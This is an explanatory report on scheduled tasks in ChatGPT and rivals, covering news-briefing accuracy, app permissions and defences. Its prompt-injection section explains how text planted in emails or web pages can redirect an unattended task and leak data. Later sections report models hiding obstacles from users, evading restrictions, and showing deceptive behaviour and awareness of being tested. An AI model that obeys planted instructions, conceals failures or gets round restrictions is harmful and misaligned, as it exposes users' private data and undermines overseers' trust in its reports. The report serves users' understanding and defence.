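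Microsoft sells several products called Copilot, and more than one of them has a scheduler. The consumer version is the only rival here with a free offer. Windows Central's *Microsoft just turned Copilot into a cross‑device reminder machine* reports that free users can create five reminders and Microsoft 365 subscribers twenty. Each reminder can bring a different message, such as a new Portuguese word every day. These reminders overlap with the simpler uses of ChatGPT's three free tasks. Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* describes a product that lets consumers hand over larger jobs, such as a weekly email about a company's shares.

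Employees with a Copilot licence can schedule prompts in Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat* announces that these will now be called scheduled tasks, the name OpenAI and Anthropic also use. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, if an administrator switches the feature off, employees can no longer see or manage their scheduled prompts, but the prompts keep running until their schedules finish. An employee could therefore keep receiving a weekly report without being able to cancel it.

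Perplexity, an AI search company, calls its version Tasks. The details here come from other companies and are the least certain in the table. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity adds scheduled tasks feature for Pro and Enterprise users* reported in 2025 that subscribers could schedule a basic search or a longer research job, and that Perplexity had not disclosed any limit on the number or frequency of tasks. Guideflow's *How to change scheduled task recurrence to daily in Perplexity* shows a daily option. Android Authority gave the price of Perplexity Pro in May 2026 as $204 a year, or $17 a month.

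At about $20 a month, ChatGPT Plus allows five tasks, the lowest published limit of these services. Someone who wants a dozen light tasks, such as weekly summaries or birthday reminders, would do better with Claude or, in the United States, Gemini Spark. The difference is smaller for heavy tasks, because Google and Anthropic limit the amount of computing instead of the number of tasks. This also makes it harder to know in advance whether a task will run. A Spark subscriber can set up twenty tasks, then find that the evening's tasks didn't run because making videos with Gemini that afternoon used up the computing allowance.

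## News briefings and news monitoring

ChatGPT can follow the news in several ways. A daily briefing covers a broad subject and arrives whether or not much has happened. An alert on a named topic is a monitoring task, so the user gets a message only when ChatGPT finds a change. A personal digest draws on the user's own chats and email, and may contain little news. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* suggests that people who miss Pulse, the earlier daily digest, prompt ChatGPT for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails". ChatGPT responds with a morning message about the user's interests, travel, bills and appointments.

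In each case the model has to find, select, date and summarise information, but the difficulties differ.

| | Daily briefing | Alert on a named topic | Personal digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search the web on a broad subject | Search again and again for one event, however reporters word it | Search old chats and the inbox |
| Selecting | Pick a few reports out of many | Decide whether a report adds anything new | Guess what matters to this person |
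| Dating | Leave out old stories | Tell a new event from a new article about an old one | Work out which "Thursday" an email meant, and whether a later email changed it |
| Summarising | Shorten several reports without altering the facts | State one change | Combine details from separate messages |

Users can check a digest against their own email. A missed alert is harder to notice, because receiving no alert could mean that nothing happened or that the search failed. Readers can check the items in a briefing, but they can't see which stories are missing.

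Researchers have mostly tested AI assistants on the news by asking them specific questions. The results are good evidence of how well assistants find, date and summarise news, but weak evidence of whether an assistant would pick the right five stories for a briefing.

### How accurate assistants are on the news

The test most like a scheduled briefing is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent from day to day, even though the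 facts hadn't changed.

Two tests from late August 2026 reached different conclusions about how well chatbots handle false claims. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reported that every chatbot caught this falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), however, found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims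 circulating online, even after it had published fact checks of them.

The two largest tests of 2026 produced different results for ChatGPT. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. About 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The four chatbots did worse on elections, with errors in nearly 36 percent of their answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

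Three months earlier, ChatGPT's models had come last. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles over 14 days in February, and put them to six models with web search, usually within a day of publication. The scores were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
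| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the models. Forum AI lists GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5, among those it tested. The scoring also differed. Suzgun and colleagues checked one detail per question, while Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if any claim in it was false, which penalises longer answers.

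Forum AI's method is closer to a briefing, where the model writes freely and can make a mistake anywhere. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from about 87 percent to about 70 percent. As a rough estimate, if ChatGPT's 9 percent applied to briefings, about two of a month's weekday briefings would contain an error. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its human experts 86 percent of the time, so the large gaps between chatbots are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

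The best-known test is an older one, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45 percent of them. The figure was 36 percent for ChatGPT and 76 percent for Gemini. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience, but they also found that the share of answers with a significant problem on the BBC's own questions had fallen to 37 percent, from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study.

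The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the figure came from assistants that were by then more than a year old. Even the two large tests of 2026 predate GPT-5.6 Luna, the default model for free users.

### Wrong sources and old news

In the 2025 study, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers, including links that didn't support the text and answers with no source at all. Fewer answers, 20 percent, had significant factual errors. Gemini raised the sourcing figure, with problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*.

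A chatbot can also get its facts right while relying on poor sources. ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors in Forum AI's test, but 51 percent of its answers on foreign policy cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. For example, it cited the Russian broadcaster RT to explain why the American left criticises Donald Trump. Claude had the best sources but still made factual errors in 41 percent of its answers. The links under a briefing are therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

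Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5 percent of errors to failed searches, in which the model found nothing useful or found a page on the same subject with different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but models that relied on English shipping sites answered 10 to 12 percent. When the models had the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer. All six models did worst on Hindi, averaging 79 percent accuracy against 89 to 91 percent for the other five regions. A briefing on Indian news is therefore likely to contain more mistakes than one on American politics.

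Errors caused by outdated information are harder to count. Suzgun and colleagues classed only 1.8 percent of errors as confusion about time, but thought the true share was higher because many wrong-page errors also involved dates. For example, models confused the date of an event with the date of the article, or a decree with the vote that preceded it. In the EBU and BBC study, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The number of hosts was fixed, while the death toll kept changing, like most subjects people want briefings about.

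### The difference a schedule makes

None of these tests used scheduled tasks, so the comparison here is reasoning rather than a finding.

A scheduled briefing reuses a saved instruction, so the user can improve it over several days. Someone who types a new question each morning is unlikely to remember to list preferred sources and ask for publication dates every time.

The main disadvantage is that people may check a briefing less carefully. Someone who asks a live question wants the answer at that moment and can challenge it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that asking follow-up questions is the most common use of chatbots for news, reported by 42 percent of people who get news this way. Someone who reads a briefing in a notification may never open the chat. A long run of accurate briefings could make this worse by giving the reader less reason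 to check.

Mistakes can also repeat. A search that brings up the wrong page on Tuesday may well find the right one on Wednesday, as Full Fact's title suggests, but a mistake in the instruction stays until the user corrects it. For example, a task might ask for "the health minister's latest statements" and name a minister who has since resigned. Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by changing one detail in questions about real events. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 19 percent. Grok 4 did best, at 70 percent. The researchers used only 100 English questions per model and designed them to mislead, so everyday mistakes may do less damage.

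Monitoring tasks can draw on previous runs, so an error in one result could also carry into later ones. If Monday's alert gives the wrong death toll, Tuesday's run might compare new figures with that number and report a rise that never happened.

### How many people get news this way

Few people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, found in its 2026 survey that 10 percent of people use them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. The share was 17 percent among the youngest adults, and only 1 percent of all respondents called AI their main source of news. A later survey by the institute covered fewer countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reported that 9 percent of people in six countries used AI for news, three times the share in 2024.

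Press Gazette gives the institute's UK figure as 4 percent, but *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The institute counted only weekly use of standalone chatbots, so Ofcom may have used a broader definition.

Trust in news from chatbots is much higher among people who use them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 percent of the public trusted it, including 44 percent of chatbot users and 17 percent of non-users. Simon found that 72 percent of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. These surveys can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. When asked why they use AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, while only 21 percent said it was more reliable than other sources.

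Press Gazette reports that 42 percent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often open the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. The true share may be lower still, since people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have. None of the surveys asked about scheduled briefings.

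### What publishers fear

Publishers earn money from visits, through adverts and subscriptions, and they lose a visit when a summary satisfies the reader. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4 percent of all respondents said they often or always click through to news sites from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines. Far fewer people use chatbots for news, which explains most of the gap.

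Search traffic is the larger worry for publishers for now, because search engines increasingly put AI summaries above their links. The EBU and BBC report that the number of readers reaching the *Financial Times* from search has fallen by 25 to 30 percent. News executives expect Google to send publishers about 43 percent less traffic within three years, according to a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. Scheduled briefings could also reduce traffic that doesn't depend on search, by replacing readers' morning visits to a newspaper's home page.

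Publishers also worry about their reputations. The EBU's Luis Jiménez complained in Advanced Television's report that AI companies place themselves "between newsrooms and audiences" and hide bylines and editorial principles from readers. BBC research published alongside the 2025 study found that 42 percent of British adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

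OpenAI responded to the BBC's first study, in February 2025, by saying that ChatGPT helps people discover good journalism through summaries, quotes and clear links. It added that publishers can control how they appear in its search. The links help only if readers open them. A publisher that blocks ChatGPT protects its articles but gives up any visits the links would have brought.

### Rewriting a vague request

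The battery task, "every weekday at 7:30 send me five headlines on battery research", sets a time and a number. It doesn't say which sources to use, how recent the news must be or what to do on a quiet day. With the timing left in the schedule, a better instruction would be:

```
Report up to five new developments in battery research.

Use only Reuters, Nature Energy, Joule and Chemical & Engineering News.
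If you can't open one of them, tell me which. Don't replace it.

Include only work first published in the last four days that earlier
briefings in this chat haven't covered. If an earlier briefing was
wrong or a fact has changed, put the correction first.

Write at most 40 words per item. Give the publication date and a link
to the page you read. Copy figures exactly. Say whether the item is a
laboratory result, a company's claim or a product on sale.

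If nothing qualifies, write "Nothing new" and stop.
```

The list of sources addresses the most common failure, landing on the wrong page, and keeps out carmakers' press releases and shops' blogs. The next line is there because ChatGPT can't open every site and might otherwise use a different one without telling you. The BBC, for example, restricts AI companies' access to its articles. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2 percent of answers, even though every question came from a BBC article.

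The four-day window keeps out old news. Monday's briefing has to cover the three days since Friday's, and the fourth day allows for a late or failed run. The overlap could make the same story appear twice, so the instruction also rules out repeats. If ChatGPT overlooks that rule, the reader will notice the repetition, whereas a 24-hour window would leave out weekend news without the reader noticing. Asking for corrections should stop an error in one briefing from carrying over into the next.

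A limit of 40 words per item leaves less room for mistakes and makes the briefing quicker to check. The date and link let the reader see whether a story is new and whether the source supports it. The instruction "Copy figures exactly" is there because Suzgun and colleagues observed that models tended to convert or round numbers, such as turning 35.76 km into 40 km. The labels keep readers from mistaking a promising laboratory cell for a battery they can buy.

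The last line allows ChatGPT to report that there is nothing new. In the 2025 study, assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so a model told to send five headlines will probably send five, however old or trivial. A "Nothing new" message also confirms that the task ran.

Nobody has tested this instruction, and ChatGPT may not follow all of it. The EBU and BBC also told assistants which sources to use "where possible", and still found serious sourcing problems in nearly a third of answers. Opening one link in each briefing takes less than a minute and would soon expose a mistake that repeats every day, but it would catch only some occasional mistakes.

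## What a task may read and do while the user is away

The battery task reads public web pages and writes only to its own chat, so a bad run does little harm beyond giving the user a wrong headline. A task that works with email could reveal private messages or send something in the user's name. Users control this risk through separate permissions to run, to read and to make changes.

Creating a task lets ChatGPT run it on schedule without asking again, but doesn't give the task access to anything. A task can read Gmail only if the user has connected their account and a ChatGPT setting allows reading. It needs further permission to change something outside ChatGPT, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Connecting Gmail doesn't create a task, as OpenAI points out, so someone can use their inbox in ordinary chats with nothing running in the background.

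### The permission levels

On 18 June 2026, the day after the Scheduled page came out, OpenAI began letting users choose whether ChatGPT asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before making important changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives newer names for what appear to be the same levels, and adds one at which ChatGPT never asks.

| June 2026 | Late 2026 | Reading an email | Making a low-risk change | Sending a reply |
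|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Ask before making changes | Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Ask only before important changes | Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Not on the June list | Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if the app supports it |

The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions", so a new task can usually read a connected inbox without asking. Users may find "Allow all actions" in the settings for a single app or connected account, where OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk, but it isn't in the menu that covers a whole account.

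OpenAI says an action may need review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, editing a record, changing security settings and buying something. It doesn't specify exactly what separates low-risk actions from higher-risk ones.

### From an incoming email to a reply

Suppose a freelance translator with a Plus subscription asks ChatGPT to check Gmail every hour for messages from a client and draft replies. ChatGPT starts each run without asking for approval, because the translator agreed to the schedule when creating the task.

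The run then has to open the client's message. Under "Always ask", it stops and waits for permission, so that level doesn't suit hourly checks. Under the other levels, it reads the message and writes a reply in the task's chat, which needs no further permission because it changes nothing outside ChatGPT.

It is harder to predict whether ChatGPT will ask before saving the reply in Gmail's drafts folder. Under "Allow read actions", it has to ask first. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it might not ask, but OpenAI lists creating a record among the actions that may need review. A trial run would show the translator whether it asks.

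If the translator has asked ChatGPT to send the reply as well, the task will normally pause and show an approval card that describes the app and the proposed action. The translator can deny the action or allow it once. The card may also offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow", which change what happens in future runs, so "Allow once" is the right choice for someone who only means to approve one reply.

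With a personal ChatGPT account, the translator can change the general permission setting under Plugins or, in some versions, Apps. Each connected account can also have its own setting, so a work inbox can be stricter than a personal one. OpenAI doesn't describe a way to set permissions for a single task. If the translator loosens Gmail's permissions to save time in live chats, the change also applies to scheduled tasks that run while the translator is away.

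In a company or school workspace, administrators choose the default level and can set a different one for each app. Members don't get an "Always allow" option on approval cards. ChatGPT is also limited in Gmail to what the connected Google account has authorised. Choosing a stricter level in ChatGPT leaves the account connected, so a user who wants to end access has to disconnect it.

ChatGPT Work can reach private accounts through its browser as well as through connected apps. Since 25 August, Plus and Pro users have been able to sign in to some websites there and leave Work to finish a job. The browser may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI says the model never sees the password, and that Work always asks before consequential actions such as completing a payment.

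### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction from the user. When OpenAI announced new protections in February 2026, it said the attacker's aim is to mislead an AI system into following malicious instructions or revealing sensitive information.

The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as text. In the translator's task, the model reads the stored instruction, "draft a reply to this client", and then the client's email. That email could contain a paragraph asking the assistant to include details from other messages in its reply. The model is trained to follow the stored instruction and treat the email only as material, so it usually ignores such a request, but it sometimes complies.

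This can happen in a live chat too, but the user has less chance to notice it in an unattended run. Someone watching ChatGPT work might see it open an unrelated message and stop it. The translator sees only the result, perhaps hours later, and a reply can look normal even if the run did something else along the way. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

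A recurring task gives an attack more chances to succeed. Text planted on a web page might have no effect on Monday's run but succeed on Thursday's. Because monitoring tasks draw on previous runs, a successful injection could also affect later results, even after the page's owner has removed the text.

An event-triggered task, which starts when something happens in a connected app, also gives outsiders some control over when it runs. If the translator's task responds to every new email, anyone who knows the address can start a run and supply the text it reads. OpenAI allows up to 720 event-triggered runs a day across a user's tasks, so a persistent sender could make many attempts. Restricting the task to the client's address would block most strangers, but not someone who had broken into the client's account. Slack is less exposed because a task responds only in channels where the user has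 added ChatGPT. On GitHub, where programmers share code, a stranger can often propose a change to a public project.

### How often injections succeed

Models resist an attack much better when it comes directly through the chat than when it arrives in something they read (indirect injection). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported this pattern for GPT-5.6. Two months later, OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying users in ordinary chats, and GPT-6 Luna, the model for free and Go users. Sol scored 99.99 percent and Luna 99.79 percent when the test put conflicting instructions in the conversation, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. They scored 97.13 and 95.80 percent in the test of indirect injection.

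Indirect injection is the kind that threatens scheduled tasks. The table gives those results as the share of attacks that succeeded, alongside figures from *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test by the security company PromptArmor.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | 4.2% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
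| PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| PromptArmor | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

PromptArmor planted attacks in long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checked whether the model did something harmful, such as leaking data. GPT-6 Astra resisted the attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the older OpenAI model. The difference between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

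The two tests used different attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in high figures. It also built its test to get past the best models, which pushes its figures up. OpenAI has an interest in low figures. It trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in the October tests, so those models may have been unusually well prepared. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built the attacker partly because its latest models had "already saturated" the usual tests.

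These figures apply only when the material contains an attack, and most emails and news pages don't, so they aren't the chance that an ordinary run goes wrong. They matter most for a task that repeatedly reads the same planted text. If GPT-6 Luna failed 4.2 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, a task that read the text daily would have a 72 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.958³⁰).

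The real risk is probably lower, because a model that resists a particular attack once tends to resist it again. According to Anthropic's figures for an earlier Claude model, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79 percent after eight attempts. The actual rate was 78.6 percent after 200. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1 percent, which is still a serious risk for anyone whose task faces a determined attacker.

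OpenAI doesn't state which model runs a given task, so users can't tell which of these figures comes closest to their own risk.

### Lockdown Mode and other defences

OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and doesn't claim to have solved it. Its defences include training, monitoring and limits on how data can leave ChatGPT. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI opened to all logged-in users on 4 June 2026, is the strictest defence that users can enable themselves.

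For an injection to steal data, the planted text has to influence the model, and the model then has to send the data somewhere the attacker can see it. Lockdown Mode mainly blocks the second step. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, when the mode is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and can't download files or use deep research or agent mode. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes in connected apps when these conflict with its protections.

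Those restrictions would affect many scheduled tasks. The battery briefing might miss the morning's news because the stored pages were out of date, and the translator's hourly Gmail check might not work at all. OpenAI's article doesn't explain what happens to existing tasks when someone turns on Lockdown Mode. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which might get a task working again but would leave it without that protection when it reads outside material.

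Even with Lockdown Mode on, planted text can change an answer. For example, instructions hidden in an uploaded file could make a summary wrong without sending any data out. OpenAI also warns that attackers may still be able to steal data, including through apps. It recommends Lockdown Mode only for people and organisations with sensitive data.

For most people, a better defence is to give each task only the access it needs. A task that can read strangers' messages, search a private inbox and send email has everything an attacker needs to steal data. The translator can remove one of these abilities by keeping replies in the chat and sending them personally. The battery task doesn't need Gmail, so its instruction shouldn't mention it. A user could also keep web research and email in separate tasks, but the instruction alone doesn't prevent a task from using an app the account allows.

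Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app in a managed workspace, so administrators have to decide which apps people using the mode need. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk and advises against allowing changes whose effects an attacker might be able to see. Adding a note to a private calendar is therefore safer than posting a comment on a public page.

### How much protection approvals give

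An approval request can stop an attack that the model has missed. If planted text leads the model to try to send the translator's invoices to a stranger, the translator can see the proposed email and deny it. This works only if the permission level requires ChatGPT to ask before sending and the translator notices something wrong.

Approvals also cause delays. If a reply needs approval at 2 a.m., the task pauses until the translator responds, so one unanswered approval request on Friday evening could stop the hourly checks all weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT makes up for the missed checks, but it tells users to look for a pending approval when a task stops responding. A task that only writes drafts in its chat avoids most of these delays, because the translator can review them all on Monday.

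People may approve requests without reading them, which is the harder problem. The closest evidence from OpenAI concerns ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and fitness data. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use this data without asking each time. It gave this as a reason for making new Health connections follow the user's general permission setting.

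That figure shows that most of these users didn't want repeated questions, even about medical information. It isn't evidence that they approve outgoing messages carelessly. A person can reasonably decide once, after some thought, to let ChatGPT read their own records when they ask about them.

An hourly task set to "Always ask" could produce 24 approval cards a day, nearly all for harmless actions. Someone who has approved the last hundred will probably look less closely at the next. OpenAI's default may protect people better, because it asks only before actions that could do real damage. But under the default, a prompt injection can influence what a task reads and writes in its chat before any card appears.

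Even a careful reader can miss a problem if the proposed action looks normal. If the card shows an email to the right client with a plausible price, the translator has little reason to check where the price came from. For messages about money, it is worth opening the original email before approving the reply.

### When a task fails without an attacker

Approvals don't help when a task fails without reporting the failure. The translator might get "no new messages from your client" when ChatGPT couldn't open Gmail. No approval card appears, because the task hasn't tried to change anything.

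OpenAI tests for a version of this, which it calls "blocker deception". The model meets an obstacle, such as a missing file, and OpenAI checks whether its final answer mentions it. Results have improved in some cases and worsened in others. In OpenAI's tests in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna disclosed obstacles in coding jobs significantly more often than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. They also did better than the older models when given a broken search tool, at least at the highest reasoning setting.

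The next month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which are available in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most of the company's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

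A missing source matters more in a scheduled task than in a live chat, because the user isn't there to notice it. Someone who has just asked for a summary of a file may remember that they forgot to attach it, but they won't be watching at three in the morning when Gmail doesn't respond. The problem is worst for monitoring tasks, which are normally silent.

OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A line in a scheduled task's instruction might also help, though OpenAI hasn't reported testing this. The translator could add, "If you can't open Gmail, or can't read a message in full, say so at the top." The translator could also ask for the time and subject of the latest message ChatGPT found, and then check them.

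Models can also take actions they shouldn't. In another October test, 鲍 reports, GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions in 28 percent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, down from 34 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's rate fell from 27 to 15.9 percent. OpenAI ran this test without the system-level controls used in finished products, so the rates in ChatGPT should be lower. An approval requirement enforced by software should still block an action if the model tries to continue without approval.

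OpenAI has treated such behaviour as serious enough to withhold a model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company scrapped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards. As models learn to recognise tests, their behaviour in them may also become a less reliable guide to how they handle ordinary tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test.

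### Shared links, private data and workplace rules

The link to a shared task leaves out the owner's name, but the task's instructions can still identify them. An instruction such as "Draft replies to Ms Okafor about the Lisbon contract" reveals a client and a job to anyone with the link. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the link, and OpenAI advises users to delete their links before they close their accounts.

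A shared task can also put its recipient at risk, because the copy uses the recipient's connected apps and ChatGPT treats the sender's instructions as the recipient's own. An attacker who got someone to schedule harmful instructions this way wouldn't need a prompt injection. Recipients should read the whole task before scheduling a copy, especially if it uses email. A member of a Business or Enterprise workspace can view a link from a personal account but can't schedule the task in that workspace.

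Personal data exports leave out scheduled tasks, shared task links and the saved versions behind those links, so people who want a record of their tasks have to make one themselves. A user who is about to delete an account should copy any instructions worth keeping.

The gap in records is smaller for companies. OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets organisations retrieve records for audits and investigations, includes scheduled tasks but not their shared links or saved versions. An investigator could therefore find an employee's current task but not the older version that colleagues received. Records of what a task did in a connected app may also be incomplete, because OpenAI says coverage depends on the app, the product and how the workspace is set up.

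Health organisations face a stricter limit. In the United States, a healthcare provider generally needs a contract called a Business Associate Agreement before another company can handle patient data for it. OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover event-triggered tasks. The company leaves them off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to use them with protected health information. A clinic therefore shouldn't set up a task that runs when a patient's email arrives, even if the task only sorts the email. This exclusion doesn't by itself mean that the agreement covers tasks that run on a timetable.

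Administrators of Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces have to allow event-triggered tasks before members can create them. Workspaces that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, don't have them. Since 8 October, Enterprise and Edu administrators have also been able to control access to plugins by role, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. For example, a company could let its sales staff connect an app that its interns can't.

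Enterprise customers can also create team tasks, which colleagues maintain together. These can use an app connection that the company has set up, so colleagues don't each have to connect their own account. The task's access then depends on the shared account. If that account can open a confidential folder, the results might reveal the folder's contents to a teammate who can't open it. The company can prevent this by connecting an account that has access only to what the team needs.

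ChatGPT may create a task called "Weekly finances update" without the user asking for it. The task can read financial data but can't move money, because Finances can't make payments or trades. People who were already using Finances may get a single notification when the task appears. Users can stop the updates without turning off their other notifications.

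## Whether the user or the assistant should decide what gets done

The translator's Gmail task checks one client's messages every hour because the translator told it to. If the translator has forgotten to bill a different client, the task won't report it, even though the evidence is in the same inbox. OpenAI has built two products that might report it. Pulse, which ran from September 2025 until the summer of 2026, chose the topics itself overnight and presented them in the morning. A dot, the always-on agent that followed, receives a goal and decides which steps to take and when. When it has nothing to do, it looks for other ways to help.

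| | Who chooses the subject | Who chooses the time | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | The user | The user | The result the user asked for |
| Task for "daily suggestions" | ChatGPT | The user | A morning message |
| Pulse | ChatGPT, with hints from the user | OpenAI, once a day | A set of cards |
| Dot | The user sets goals, and the dot adds ideas | The dot, unless the user sets a time | Messages, finished work and requests for approval |

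The "daily suggestions" task that OpenAI recommended to Pulse users is a hard case, because the user asks for a message but doesn't specify what it should contain. If one of the suggestions warns that a passport expires before a trip, ChatGPT has chosen that subject about as freely as Pulse would have.

Pulse users also had some control. They had to leave ChatGPT's memory on for Pulse to work, but they could turn Pulse off or request topics for the next day. However, they could only add requests and ratings to the other signals OpenAI used, such as news trends. The main difference with a scheduled task is that the user can read and rewrite its instruction. ChatGPT still does the guessing, but the user decides how much to allow. For example, someone tired of restaurant tips can limit the task to travel and bills, or move it to Sundays.

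### Pulse, from launch to retirement

Before Pulse existed, OpenAI's staff were already talking about help that users wouldn't have to request. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the team behind an earlier agent, Isa Fulford explained that users still had to start every job, and said that in future the agent should also do things unprompted.

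Pulse came out on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers on phones. Each night ChatGPT used past chats, feedback and its memory of the user to decide what to research. In the morning the user got five to ten cards, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). Users who connected Gmail and Google Calendar might also get a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present. The cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a question about them.

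OpenAI said it had designed Pulse to avoid keeping people scrolling, and each set of cards came to an end. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* still called it "a new feed to scroll" and asked how often people want a language model to contact them unprompted.

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that it built Pulse because a question-and-answer assistant is "limited by what you know to ask for" and always leaves the next step to the user. An early student user had been discussing how to schedule time off during a stay in Taiwan. Pulse suggested planning the breaks around when train tickets go on sale, which the student would never have looked up.

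The same trial produced evidence against leaving the choice to ChatGPT. Many of the students found Pulse useful only after they told it what they wanted to see. OpenAI responded by adding more ways to give feedback, and warned that Pulse might still offer tips for a project the user had already finished.

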